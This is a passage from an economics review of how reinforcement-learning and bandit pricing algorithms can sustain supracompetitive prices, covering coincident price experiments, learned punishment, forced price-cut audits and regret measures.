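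Xu and Zhao therefore regard the cycles that Banchio and Mantegazza describe as a symptom, and think that the repeated inflation of low-price estimates keeps prices high. This explanation is convincing when the price list is long and δ is high. It can't account for the two-price example, where the sellers returned to 2 together once even though δ is zero and nothing inflates an estimate. Coupling can therefore restore high prices without inflation, but inflation helps explain why they last so long in larger markets.

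Xu and Zhao's learners also eventually competed in the investment game, even at g = 1.87 with α = 0.005 and ε = 0.00001. That ε is far below the 0.74 at which Banchio and Mantegazza's threshold would rule out cooperation. The time they took to start competing rose sharply with g, because a player that gains very little from keeping its money takes a long time to learn to keep it.

### Which long-run result applies?

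Douglas and colleagues prove that sellers with a constant ε never learn to collude, however small ε is, but Banchio and Mantegazza find that learners with a constant ε can favour the high price nearly all the time. Both results can be true because the learners form their estimates differently and the two papers address different questions about them.

The sellers in Douglas and colleagues' model use plain averages of all their past profits, while Q-learners with a constant α give more weight to recent profits. Suppose a seller has undercut successfully 100 times, so it estimates a profit close to 1.25 at a price of 0.5, compared with 1 at a price of 2. If its rival then matches the cut, a Q-learner with α = 0.1 needs only five periods at a profit of 0.625 before the higher price looks better again. A seller that uses plain averages needs 67, and more if it has undercut successfully for longer.

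Plain averages also equalise the learning rates, at least while behaviour is steady. Take a seller with ε = 0.1 that has favoured 2 for a long time. It has charged 2 about 19 times as often as 0.5, so it revises that average 19 times as often. But each new profit at 0.5 moves its average 19 times as far, because that average contains fewer past profits. The two effects cancel, so both estimates adjust at the same speed. This stops being true when the seller changes its favourite price, because the share of each price in its history no longer matches its current behaviour. Douglas and colleagues' extension to other algorithms requires similarly steady behaviour.

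Douglas and colleagues count only permanently high prices as collusion, so their theorem doesn't rule out high prices that recur. In their simulations, however, constant-ε sellers did tend towards competitive prices.

Xu and Zhao's Q-learners also give more weight to recent profits, yet they end up competing, so the type of average can't be the whole explanation. Their result differs from Banchio and Mantegazza's because a different parameter shrinks.

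| Result | How sellers form estimates | What the theorem assumes | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and colleagues | Plain average of all past profits | ε stays fixed | Sellers never favour the high price permanently |
| Banchio and Mantegazza | More weight on recent profits | ε stays fixed and α shrinks towards zero; both start alike | Below the threshold, cycles that mostly favour the high price are possible |
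| Xu and Zhao | More weight on recent profits | α stays fixed and ε shrinks towards zero | Almost all time at the competitive price |

A real seller would have a fixed α and a fixed ε, so neither of the last two theorems describes it exactly. Cycles are the better prediction when experiments are frequent compared with the speed of learning, as in Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. When experiments are very rare, sellers should eventually compete, but this could take a long time. A seller with ε = 0.00001 that sets its price every minute would experiment only about five times a year.

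## Price experiments that coincide across sellers

Whether sellers experiment at the same time can matter more than how much they experiment. A seller that raises its price just as its rival does loses few customers to that rival. If it looks only at its own profit, it will conclude that the higher price is more profitable.

In every row of the table below, each seller in the two-price market charges 2 in half of all periods and 0.5 in the other half, so the amount of exploration is the same. The rows differ only in the share of periods in which the sellers' prices match.

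| Periods with matching prices | Average profit at 2 | Average profit at 0.5 | Price that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent choices) | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.63 | 2 |

The ranking flips when prices match about 77% of the time. Moving from 0.5 to 2 always lowers a seller's profit if the rival's price stays the same. In the bottom row the same move seems to raise profit by 0.375, because the rival always made it too. This is omitted-variable bias, in which the seller ignores the rival's price and attributes its effect to its own. Longer exploration doesn't help, since ten thousand periods with the same matching rate give the same averages as a hundred.

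### The upper-confidence-bound rule

After trying each price once, an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) bandit charges whichever price has the highest index in period t, breaking ties at random:

index(p) = average profit from p so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of times it has charged p. The square root is the bonus for rarely tried prices. It grows only slowly while the seller charges something else, so the seller retests poor prices more and more rarely. A single seller facing steady demand is guaranteed to find its best price this way.

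Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, study two UCB sellers in a prisoner's dilemma like the two-price market. They prove that if profits contain no random noise, the sellers charge identical prices from the third period on, and the share of periods at the low price shrinks to zero.

This happens even after the start that most favours the low price, in which each seller undercuts the other once in the first two periods. Both then have an average of 0 at a price of 2 and 1.25 at a price of 0.5. Both sellers therefore compute the same indices and choose the same price in period 3 and every later period.

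| Period | Prices | Average at 2 afterwards | Average at 0.5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Each undercuts the other once | 0 | 1.25 |
| 3–5 | Both charge 0.5 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 6–8 | Both charge 2 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 9 | Both charge 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | Both charge 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

In period 6 the bonus for 2 has grown large enough to outweigh the better average at 0.5, and both sellers try 2 together. From period 10 the high price has the better average for good. By period one million the sellers have charged 0.5 only about 200 times, and after the first two periods always together, so neither sees again what an undercut earns. (The theorem of Douglas and colleagues on deterministic bandits extends the result to other rules.)

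### Noisy and informative experiments

Random noise in profits gives the two sellers different records, and so different indices. Hansen and colleagues measured how much this matters in a larger market with 91 prices. Each seller's sales are 0.48 minus 0.9 times its own price plus 0.6 times its rival's, and costs are zero, so the competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. They added noise to every profit the sellers observed, ranging from ±10 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1 to ±0.1 at a ratio of 10. At each noise level, they ran 500 simulations of two million periods, using a variant of UCB that gives a smaller bonus to prices whose profits vary little.

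| Signal-to-noise ratio | Median long-run price | Runs in which the two prices end within one cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 4% |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 54% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% |

Prices stay near the competitive level when experiments are noisy and approach the monopoly level when experiments are informative. Better information makes the two sellers' records more alike, so they test the same prices at the same times. This raises prices even though better information should also help a seller find a profitable price cut.

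The demand function shows why prices naturally end up at the monopoly price. If one seller raises its price by 0.10, it loses 0.09 units of sales. If its rival always makes the same change, it loses only 0.03. Sales then seem to equal 0.48 minus 0.3 times the price, and the best price on that curve is 0.80, the monopoly price.

With enough noise, the sellers try prices at different times early on, and both discover that undercutting is profitable. Noise also makes a later return to high prices unlikely, because the sellers would have to try a high price at the same time. A seller that tries it alone earns little and lowers its estimate of that price's profit. How much noise this takes is an open question, even when the sellers have only two prices to choose from.

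Two further tests directly varied the overlap between sellers' price experiments. When both sellers used ε-greedy choice with ε fixed at 0.01, the median price was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. When one UCB seller faced a rival that instantly copied its price, the median rose from 0.47 to 0.65 at the noisiest setting and reached 0.80 at the least noisy. A monopolist running the same algorithm did almost exactly as well. The copying test is better evidence because it forces prices to coincide while keeping a UCB seller in the market, whereas switching to ε-greedy changes the whole exploration rule.

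Field evidence is weaker. Hansen and colleagues compared the prices of the two most prominent sellers of each of 830 products on Amazon, using records from 2014 and 2015. The correlations clustered near 0 and near 1, much as in the simulations. For products with the steadiest demand, judged by how regularly new reviews arrived, the two sellers' prices tended to be more correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices.

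Sellers that follow each other's prices would also produce correlations near 1. However, the median correlation was 0.54 for pairs in which neither seller had previously been identified as tracking rivals, compared with 0.14 for pairs in which both had. Shared changes in cost could also explain the pattern. The researchers could see neither costs nor algorithms, and they don't claim that their mechanism caused it.

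### Experimenting in the same phase

The Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues draw their random prices independently, so their experiments don't match as those of UCB sellers do. They do, however, experiment during the same phase, and their exploration fades at the same rate. Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, argues that this is enough to explain their high prices:

1. Each seller first estimates what its prices earn while its rival is experimenting too.
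2. Those estimates can be far from what the same prices earn once the rival has settled on its favourite.
3. Q-learning revises estimates slowly, so the errors last. As both sellers stop experimenting together, they may never find a profitable price cut.

The standard logit market shows roughly how large the first error is. Random draws from the 2020 price list average 1.699. The best reply to a rival fixed at that price is about 1.57, which is above the competitive price. If both sellers stayed at 1.57, their profit gain would be about a third. The rest of the reported 70% to 90% gain has to come from what happens as exploration fades.

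Lambin replicated the 2020 experiments and found that sellers without memory also reach supracompetitive prices. These sellers cannot punish anyone, so punishment is not necessary for high prices in this market. Lambin's theory also covers runs in which each seller settles on one fixed price, which make up 64% of the original simulations, whereas Banchio and Mantegazza's account focuses on cycles.

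Sellers with memory react when a researcher forces a price cut. Lambin sees this reaction as a second result of simultaneous experiments and slow revision, not as what keeps prices high. The two-price market suggests how this could happen. Suppose both sellers have settled on a price of 2. They rarely reach the state in which one has just undercut the other, so their estimates there may date from the experimental phase, when 0.5 looked much better than 2. If so, a forced cut puts them in that state and both charge 0.5. The price then recovers if they have learned to leave 0.5 once both are charging it. The pattern looks like punishment followed by forgiveness, though neither seller learned it as a deterrent. Audits such as *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) test separately whether such a reaction deters price cuts.

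The result for memoryless sellers seems to conflict with the 2023 experiments of Calvano and colleagues, in which memoryless sellers that explored at random priced almost at cost. A difference in demand may explain the discrepancy. In the 2023 experiments, the cheaper seller serves the whole market, so a small undercut nearly doubles its profit, and it can detect the gain even with a crude estimate. In the logit market, a small undercut barely raises profit, and a seller can easily miss the gain if its rival is experimenting while it forms its estimate. If this explanation is right, the mechanism should matter most where products differ and small price cuts bring small gains.

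### Which bandits stay competitive

If coincidence is what raises UCB sellers' prices, then algorithms that choose at random, or two sellers with different algorithms, should price lower. Bichler and colleagues tested both predictions with four bandits:

- the UCB variant that Hansen and colleagues used, with random tie-breaking;
- ε-greedy choice with a constant ε;
- Exp3 with a fixed rate of exploration;
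- Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution for what each price earns, draws one value from each distribution and charges the price with the highest draw.

The experiments ran every pairing of algorithms ten times for 250,000 periods in five markets. These markets covered all-or-nothing, linear and logit demand, and some had unequal sellers. Only UCB against UCB produced prices clearly above the competitive level. Exp3 sellers came close to the competitive price after roughly 50,000 periods, and Thompson sampling sellers did so sooner. Pairs of different algorithms also priced competitively, except for UCB with ε-greedy, which ended slightly above the competitive price.

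Profits in these markets contained no noise, which Hansen and colleagues describe as the condition most favourable to high prices among UCB sellers. Even so, the UCB sellers' prices kept jumping up and down within a run, and the average price varied widely between runs, so a firm choosing UCB could not count on high profits.

Prices in all-UCB markets fell as sellers were added, but even with ten sellers they stayed above the competitive level. The abstract of the journal version goes further, stating that supracompetitive pricing "vanishes" as sellers are added. Replacing one UCB seller with a different bandit algorithm lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. When ten sellers were divided between UCB and Exp3, prices were supracompetitive only when most sellers used UCB.

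Mixing different algorithms doesn't always keep prices low, though. The UCB variant also reached noticeably high prices against the standard UCB rule, so two sellers' algorithms can differ and still be similar enough for their price experiments to coincide. An antitrust authority that checked only for identical programs would miss this case.

Starting at different times is not a complete remedy either. When one seller was alone in the market for the first 50,000 periods, it learned to charge a high price. It began cutting that price as soon as a rival entered, but with either Exp3 or Thompson sampling, it still had not fully reached the competitive price 200,000 periods later. By then, Exp3 had given some low prices such small probabilities that the seller almost never tried them.

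The competitive bandits also did less well in a simulation based on the American breakfast cereal market, with 24 products sold by five firms. In one of the simulated local markets, about half of the Thompson sampling runs ended with high prices, and Bichler and colleagues think slow learning may be the cause. Random choice therefore keeps sellers' price experiments from coinciding in small markets, but there is less evidence that it does so in large ones.

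### Independent exploration followed by high prices

The estimate-then-optimize sellers studied by Baek and colleagues draw their first prices independently and can still end up close to the monopoly price. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that the earlier results suggest, which is that prices end up competitive if sellers explore independently.

With two sellers, each one's sales are a − b × (own price) + c × (rival's price), plus noise. After the exploration phase, each seller refits its demand line every period, without the rival's price, and the price it charges works out as

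price = (a + cR − ckU) / (2(b − ck))

Here U is the seller's average past price, R is its rival's, and k is how much the rival's price has tended to rise when the seller's price rose by 1. If the sellers have explored independently, k is close to zero and the formula reduces to (a + cR)/(2b), the seller's best reply to the rival's average price.

The problem starts with the next few prices. With a = b = 1 and c = 0.5, the competitive price is 0.667, the monopoly price is 1, and the true loss of sales from raising a price by 1 is always 1. Suppose both sellers explored for ten periods, with uncorrelated prices that averaged 0.5 and had a standard deviation of 0.05. Ignoring noise in demand, the formula gives the following path.

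| Period after exploration | k | Apparent loss of sales if price rises by 1 | Price both charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.710 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.817 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.898 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.939 |

In the first period both sellers correctly conclude that 0.5 was too low, and both raise their prices. Neither sees the other's increase. Each loses fewer sales than it would have if it had raised its price alone, so its fitted line becomes flatter and implies a higher price. Both sellers then raise their prices again, which further strengthens the correlation between their prices.

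Baek and colleagues prove that this correlation persists. Suppose both sellers are charging more than their past averages, and one is about to drop back to its average. Its rival's average price is still rising, which the seller sees as stronger demand, so it keeps its price up.

The same thing happens in reverse when both sellers start too high. They cut their prices together, each gains fewer customers than a lone price cut would bring, and they stop cutting too soon. For sellers that explore around the same average price, with very little random variation and a long time to adjust, the final price depends on that average in a simple way:

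- Below the competitive price, they end at the monopoly price.
- Between the competitive and the monopoly price, they stay where they started.
- Above the monopoly price, they come down to it.

Near the boundary, the outcome depends on chance. When both sellers explored at a level of around 0.66, about a quarter of 2,500 simulated runs stayed near the competitive price, and most of the others moved close to the monopoly price.

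More varied exploration lowers prices because it gives each seller more data in which its own price moved and its rival's did not move with it. The amount of exploration matters only relative to the size of the joint price movements that follow. In the simulations based on Boston rents, which treat 801 homes as separate sellers, at least nine in ten rents ended above the competitive level unless exploration was centred close to that level.

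*Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) presents a related model in which sellers also fit straight lines to their sales but never stop experimenting. Each seller varies its price around a fixed central price for a batch of periods, fits the line to that batch, and then moves the central price part of the way towards the estimated optimum. Under certain conditions on demand, prices converge to the competitive level if the experiments are independent, or if they are correlated but every seller observes all its rivals' prices and includes them in its estimates. When sellers see only their own prices and their experiments are positively correlated, prices settle above the competitive level.

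Sellers in both models can explore independently and ignore their rivals' prices, but the outcomes differ because the sellers learn from different data. Light and Wang's sellers learn from deliberate experiments made while the central prices stay fixed. Baek and colleagues' sellers learn from their whole history, including periods when both prices drifted in the same direction. Independent exploration is therefore enough only if the rest of the data contains no joint price movements, or if fresh experiments outweigh them. The same problem can arise without a demand model, as it does for Banchio and Mantegazza's coupled Q-learners, which also explore independently.

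Even deliberate experiments may coincide. Light and Wang note that Amazon limits how often software can request data and change prices, which encourages sellers to reprice in batches at regular clock times. Repricing firms may update many clients' prices on one schedule, some tools reset prices at night when sales are low, and many prices change at once around events such as Black Friday. A seller that wanted to randomise when it experiments might have only a few update windows to choose from.

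## Memory, patience and learned punishment

The explanations so far depend on sellers' mistakes. A seller keeps its price high because it never tested a cut, tested one at a bad moment, or mistook the effect of its rival's price for the effect of its own. If sellers remember past prices and care about future profits, prices can stay high without any mistake, because the profit a seller gains from a cut today can be smaller than the profit it loses later.

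In the two-price market with δ = 0.9, suppose a seller's rival follows the Pavlov rule, charging 2 if both sellers chose the same price last period and 0.5 otherwise. If the seller always charges 2, it earns 1 per period, for a discounted total of 10. If it cuts to 0.5 once and then follows the same rule as its rival, it earns 1.25, then 0.625 while both charge 0.5, and then 1 per period again. The discounted total is then 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.91, so the cut loses money, and further testing would only confirm this.

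The cut gains 0.25 now and loses 0.375 one period later, so it is unprofitable if δ is above 2/3. If the rival charged 0.5 forever after a cut, the cut would be unprofitable for any δ above 0.4. But a rival without memory can't respond to a cut, and a seller with δ = 0 ignores the later loss. Memory and patience make high prices possible but don't guarantee them, because the competitive price of 0.5 is still an equilibrium. Neither seller gains by charging a different price if the other always charges 0.5.

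### The 2020 experiments

Calvano and colleagues tested whether Q-learners find such strategies by trial and error. Two sellers with identical costs faced the usual logit demand, remembered last period's prices and had a δ of 0.95. They chose from 15 equally spaced prices from 1.43, just below the competitive price, to 1.97, just above the monopoly price. A run counted as settled once neither seller's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods.

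The profit gains of 70% to 90% cover the whole range of settings, but most of the detailed results come from 1,000 runs with α = 0.15 and a fade-out rate of β = 0.000004. At that rate, random draws alone test each Q-value about 20 times. The average profit gain in these runs was 85%. The sellers settled on the same constant price in 28% of runs and on different constant prices in 37%. The remaining runs ended in price cycles, most two periods long.

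Most of the gain disappeared when sellers were impatient or had no memory. At δ = 0.35, the gain was only 16%, not far above the 12% that rounding to the nearest available price can produce. It rose slightly at even lower values of δ, which the researchers attribute to δ's effect on the speed of learning. Sellers without memory also earned little more than rounding could explain. In Lambin's replication, however, sellers without memory still charged supracompetitive prices in the same market, so the experiments don't settle how much of the effect depends on memory.

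In these experiments, the profit gain tended to be highest when exploration lasted long and α was low, although exploring too long or lowering α too far eventually reduced it. With three sellers, the gain was 64%, and it rose to almost 75% when the researchers made exploration fade more slowly and lowered α to suit the larger table. These results are easier to explain if sellers need experience to learn a punishment scheme than if missed opportunities are the whole cause of high prices, since more exploration should then lower prices.

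### The forced price-cut test

Once the sellers had settled on their pricing rules, Calvano and colleagues tested what would happen after a price cut. They forced one seller to break its rule for one period and charge the price that would earn it the most against its rival's current price. From the next period on, both sellers followed their learned rules.

When one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival usually cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. For example, when both sellers had settled on 1.78, the rival's next price was about 1.54 on average, whether the forced cut was large or small. The seller that had made the cut moved to a similar level, raising its price after a deep cut and lowering it further after a shallow one.

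The further cut is what a price war would look like. A pair of rules that simply drifted back to their resting point would not be expected to move away from it first. Because of the price war, a forced cut from 1.78 lowered the seller's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average. Across all starting prices, more than 95% of cuts were unprofitable. Settings with harsher punishments also had higher profit gains, with a correlation of 0.76.

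Calvano and colleagues also compared each seller's rule with the best reply to its rival's rule. In about half of the runs, both sellers were playing best replies at the prices they reached. Across all runs, sellers lost only 0.2% of their profit on average by not playing best replies. Their rules were almost never optimal in every one of the 225 states, most of which the sellers rarely visited.

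The learned rules are easier to interpret in a smaller market. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) simulated sellers with no costs and six possible prices, from 0 to 5. Sixty customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if its price is at most 4. The most successful Q-learners adopted win-stay lose-shift, another name for Pavlov. When two sellers both charge 4, each earns 120, and a seller that cuts to 3 earns 180. If both then charge the competitive price of 1 for one period, each earns 30 instead of 120. At Werner's δ of 0.95, that loss of 90 is worth 85.5 today, more than the 60 gained from the cut.

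### Sellers that move in turn

Rival firms are unlikely to reprice at the same moment, so Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, let two Q-learners take turns setting prices. Each price stays fixed while the other seller chooses, and a seller bases its choice only on its rival's current price. That price shows whether the rival has cut, so the seller needs no record of earlier prices.

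When the sellers had few prices to choose from, they often reached collusive equilibria with learned rewards and punishments. As the number of available prices grew, they more often ended up in Edgeworth cycles, in which the sellers undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price. Petrol prices often follow this pattern. Klein notes that these cycles are generally not equilibria, although average prices are still above the competitive level.

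Conjeaud and colleagues' memoryless sellers, by contrast, did not keep prices high when they rarely changed prices at the same time. The difference is that Klein's sellers can respond to the price they see. Taking turns may also help them coordinate, because a seller that raises its price must keep it there while its rival decides whether to follow. Calvano and colleagues question whether that commitment is realistic for software that can change a price at any time.

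### How much memory and patience add

Asker and colleagues added memory and patience one after the other, in the market where the cheaper seller serves everyone and the monopoly price is 10. Their sellers again began with optimistic starting values. In the experiments with memory, the sellers could choose from 25 prices, and the highest competitive price was 2.51. Each row summarises 100 runs.

| Updating | Memory | δ | Median final price |
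|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous | None | 0 | 8.34 |
| Asynchronous | Last period's prices | 0 | 8.75 |
| Asynchronous | Last period's prices | 0.95 | 10.00 |
| Synchronous | None | 0 | 2.13 |
| Synchronous | Last period's prices | 0.95 | 6.25 |

Memory alone made little difference to the asynchronous sellers. At δ = 0, where the threat of later punishment could not have influenced them, their prices were already more than 80% of the way from 2.51 to 10. Adding patience raised the median price to the monopoly level.

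Punishment may not explain that last step. A high δ also inflates the estimates for low prices, as Xu and Zhao showed for sellers without memory, and this comparison includes no patient sellers without memory. The size of the step also depends on where it starts. Asynchronous sellers had only 1.25 left to gain, whereas memory and patience together raised the synchronous sellers' median by about 4.

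The result applies to optimistic sellers, which would have charged high prices even without memory or patience. The sellers in the 2020 experiments explored at random and lost most of their profit gain without patience. In the 2023 experiments, patience (δ) mattered much more when sellers explored at random. How much memory and patience contribute therefore depends on how high prices would have been without them.

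### Why synchronous sellers also price high

Synchronous sellers calculate what every price would have earned, and at δ = 0 this leads them to the competitive price. At δ = 0.95 they can still calculate this period's profit from a price cut, but they also need to know how their rival would respond next period, which they can't calculate.

In the two-price market with δ = 0.9, suppose both sellers charge 2 and value doing so at 10. Each period, a synchronous seller also moves its estimate of the value of cutting its price towards 1.25 + 0.9V, where V is its highest stored Q-value for the state in which it has just undercut its rival. The immediate profit of 1.25 is correct. But V doesn't change while both sellers charge 2, because they never enter that state.

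A seller that stays at a price of 2 earns 1 per period, which is worth 10 in total at a discount factor δ of 0.9. A price cut earns 1.25 immediately plus δ times V, the value the seller expects from the periods after the cut. If V is 9, the seller's estimate for the cut settles at 9.35 and both sellers stay at 2. If V is 9.8, the estimate rises to 10.07 and the seller tries the cut. At δ = 0, V has no weight, so the seller compares 1.25 with 1 and prefers the cut.

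V could be low because the rival would start a price war. It could also be left over from an earlier phase, when the rival behaved differently, or from a random starting value. Asker and colleagues point out that even in those cases the sellers can appear to follow a trigger strategy, in which a price cut sets off lasting low prices.

Random trials lowered the synchronous sellers' median price from 6.25 to 4.59, and a third seller lowered it to 3.34. The same changes lowered the asynchronous sellers' median only from 10 to 9.58 and 9.17. Random trials removed less than half of the gap between the synchronous sellers' median and the highest competitive price. The rest could come from learned punishment or from states the sellers still hadn't tested enough.

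### Does the punishment keep the price high?

The forced price-cut test shows that a rival reacts to a cut. Whether that reaction keeps prices high depends on what sellers would gain from cutting prices in other ways.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* summarises work in which Epivent and Lambin forced a seller in the 2020 market to raise its price instead of cutting it, and the same price war followed. When they shifted the price list below the competitive price, sellers also punished increases towards that price. A rule that responds to every price change can still deter cuts, and Epivent and Lambin accept that it can be part of an equilibrium. But nobody has documented a human cartel that punishes a member for raising its price.

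*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, a November 2026 audit, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market for two million periods each and then switched learning off. Prices averaged 0.67 on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Test of the trained pairs | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one seller to cut its price for one period | The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, by 0.30 on average |
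| Force one seller up to the monopoly price for one period | The rival cut its price in 960 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51 |
| Start from each of the 225 states | Every state led back to the same price or cycle in 914 pairs |
| Compare profits before and after the one-period cut | The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs |
| Calculate the best possible plan against the rival's fixed rule | The plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average |

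The third row makes the recovery after a forced cut less informative. If every state leads back to the same price, prices recover from any disturbance, not just a cut. Recovery is also common without learning. Pairs of random Q-tables returned to their earlier price in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs, though the random pairs took almost three times as long.

The last two rows cover different deviations from the learned rule. In the one-period test, the seller cuts its price once and then returns to its learned rule, gaining 0.035 in the period of the cut and losing 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards. The best plan can include any sequence of prices, chosen knowing exactly how the rival will respond to each one. For example, a seller might follow its cut with prices that the rival's rule happens not to punish.

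By a rough calculation, a permanent undercut would raise profit by about 10% against a rival that always charged 1.775. These plans gain 17.5% on average, so many of them probably also lead the rival to charge higher prices. Hardly any real seller could find such a plan, because it depends on knowing the rival's price in all 225 states, and a rival that was still learning would change its rule. The audit therefore proves that the punishments fail to deter some profitable deviations, but not that a learning seller would find them.

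This result is hard to reconcile with the equilibrium check in the 2020 experiments. Calvano and colleagues found mutual best replies in about half of their runs, but the audit found them in only one of 1,024 pairs. The audit's explanation is that the earlier check probably tested only changes to one price at a time, keeping the rest of the seller's rule fixed. Training could also matter, because the audit restarted play from random prices every 10,000 periods. Five pairs were trained until their rules were stable, with no restarts, and still left an average gain of 10.4%. This is some evidence that the restarts aren't the whole explanation, but five pairs is a small sample.

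Q-learners can learn collusive equilibria, in which punishment makes every deviation unprofitable. But den Boer and colleagues found that learning them takes too long to matter for the firm's objective.

The audit also varied the number of prices sellers could choose from while keeping the training time fixed. The price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200. With 200 prices, each seller has eight million Q-values to learn in two million periods, so it can't update most of them even once. The best reply to a rival that prices at random is a price of about 1.57, which would give an index close to 0.23. Most of these sellers had probably learned little beyond that reply, so punishment isn't needed to explain their slightly raised prices.

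### Trained sellers with new rivals

If each seller had learned a general way to collude on price, it should still work against another seller trained in the same way. In Calvano and colleagues' re-matching experiment, profit gains fell sharply, but the sellers were allowed to keep learning. Three later teams switched learning off to test the learned pricing rules by themselves.

According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Eschenbaum and colleagues paired sellers from training runs that differed only in their random draws, using a version of the market with 20 prices. Average prices fell to the competitive level. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that each seller had adapted too closely to its training partner. When the audit repeated the test with 2,000 random pairings, its price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

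Asker and colleagues found a smaller effect in a market with 15 possible prices between 2 and 10, where the highest competitive price is 2.57. When sellers met new rivals with learning turned off, the average price fell from 9.08 to 4.73 for asynchronous sellers and from 3.91 to 3.13 for synchronous sellers. When the asynchronous sellers kept learning, their price averaged 6.29 over the first 10,000 periods if demand was the same as in training, and 4.76 if it was different.

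Sellers that fail to coordinate with a new rival may still have learned to punish price cuts. If they learned different normal prices, each would treat the other's price as a deviation. The audit tested part of this explanation by pairing sellers whose original pairs had settled on the same price. Their index was just as low, at 0.14. These sellers could still have learned different ways to end a price war, so the test shows that coordination depends on the particular pair, but not what kept the original price high.

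Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that one version of the algorithm, in which sellers remembered only their own last price, kept prices high with new rivals. With learning off, such a seller can't respond to its rival's prices, so it can't punish a cut. The high prices that carried over most reliably to new rivals were therefore ones a rival could have undercut without any response.

### Removing the punishment

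A more direct test is to prevent sellers from retaliating and see whether prices fall. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, did this with two Q-learners in the 2020 market. They measured how much a seller's pricing differs depending on whether its rival has charged a low or a high price. The measure is 0 if the seller prices the same way in both cases and 1 if the two sets of prices never overlap. Each period, they subtracted λ times this measure from the seller's profit, which was scaled so that the monopoly profit is 1.

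Every 100 periods, each seller also updated its estimates five times using made-up experiences in which it undercut a rival that kept its price high. The table shows the average profit gain at λ = 0.2, with 20 runs for each combination.

| | No made-up cuts | Made-up, unpunished cuts |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for retaliation | 0.88 | Close to 0.88 |
| Penalty for retaliation | Partly reduced | 0.003 |

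Without made-up price cuts, the penalty only partly reduced collusion. Yet in a separate test with the penalty alone at λ = 0.5, a rival no longer reacted when the researchers forced a cut. This suggests that punishment wasn't the only thing keeping prices high. The sellers had probably stopped testing cuts as their exploration faded, so they didn't discover that nobody would retaliate.

Made-up cuts alone also had little effect on prices. This suggests that sellers who tried a real cut met retaliation and went back to the high price. Only the combination brought prices down to the competitive level, as one would expect if both retaliation and a lack of experience were keeping them high.

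However, the intervention changes more than these two things. The penalty applies to any tendency to charge less after a rival does, including an ordinary competitive response, and it alters what the seller tries to maximise. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that a large enough penalty removes every equilibrium that depends on punishment. Their proof requires λ to be at least the difference between the highest and lowest possible profit, which is roughly 1 in this market, so the support for penalties of 0.2 and 0.5 comes from the simulations.

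### When exploration alone can explain high prices

Exploration can fully explain high prices only if the sellers can't deter price cuts. Knowing that they use Q-learning isn't enough to tell whether they can, because Q-learning can be set up with or without the memory and patience that deterrence requires.

| Sellers | Can punishment deter a price cut? | Can exploration alone explain high prices? |
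|---|---|---|
| Bandits and Q-learners with no memory of prices | No | Yes, if they miss or misjudge price cuts |
| Q-learners that remember only their own last price | No | Yes, for the same reason |
| Q-learners with full memory but δ = 0 | No | Yes, if they update asynchronously |
| Patient Q-learners that see their rivals' prices | Yes | Not in general |

For the first three kinds of seller, a high price is a sign that they haven't learned what a price cut would now earn. To correct this, they need new information about price cuts once their rivals' behavior has stabilized, although learning from it can take a very long time if δ is high.

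When sellers are patient and can see a rival's price cut, more exploration can either weaken or strengthen cooperation. It can reveal price cuts that the rival doesn't punish, or give both sellers the experience they need to learn to punish them. Abada and colleagues found less cooperation when sellers with memory kept exploring at a higher rate, while in the 2020 experiments, longer exploration that eventually faded out tended to go with higher profits. Unlike exploration that fades out, continued exploration disturbs a punishment scheme after the sellers have learned it.

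A one-period price cut is not enough to tell whether such sellers have made a mistake. Frick's evidence of punishment among actor-critic sellers has the same limitation, because it rests on the same kind of cut. The stricter test holds the rival's rule fixed and calculates the best possible sequence of prices against it. If no sequence earns more than keeping the current price, further exploration against that rival would give the seller no reason to lower its price.

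## Algorithms with regret guarantees

Regret measures how good an algorithm's prices turned out to be, whatever code produced them, whereas exploration, updating and memory are features of the code itself. A theorem about sellers with low regret therefore applies to every algorithm that achieves low regret, including ones nobody has simulated.

Regret is the extra profit a seller would have earned with a better fixed rule, given the prices its rivals actually charged. Let pₜ be the seller's price in period t, rₜ its rival's price, and π(p, r) the profit from charging p against r. Over T periods, the two main versions are

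External regret = max over p of (1/T) Σₜ [π(p, rₜ) − π(pₜ, rₜ)]

Swap regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [π(σ(pₜ), rₜ) − π(pₜ, rₜ)]

External regret compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by always charging the best single price. Swap regret compares it with the profit under the best list of replacements, one for each price, such as "whenever you charged 4, charge 3.99 instead". A list can replace every price with the same one, so swap regret is never lower than external regret.

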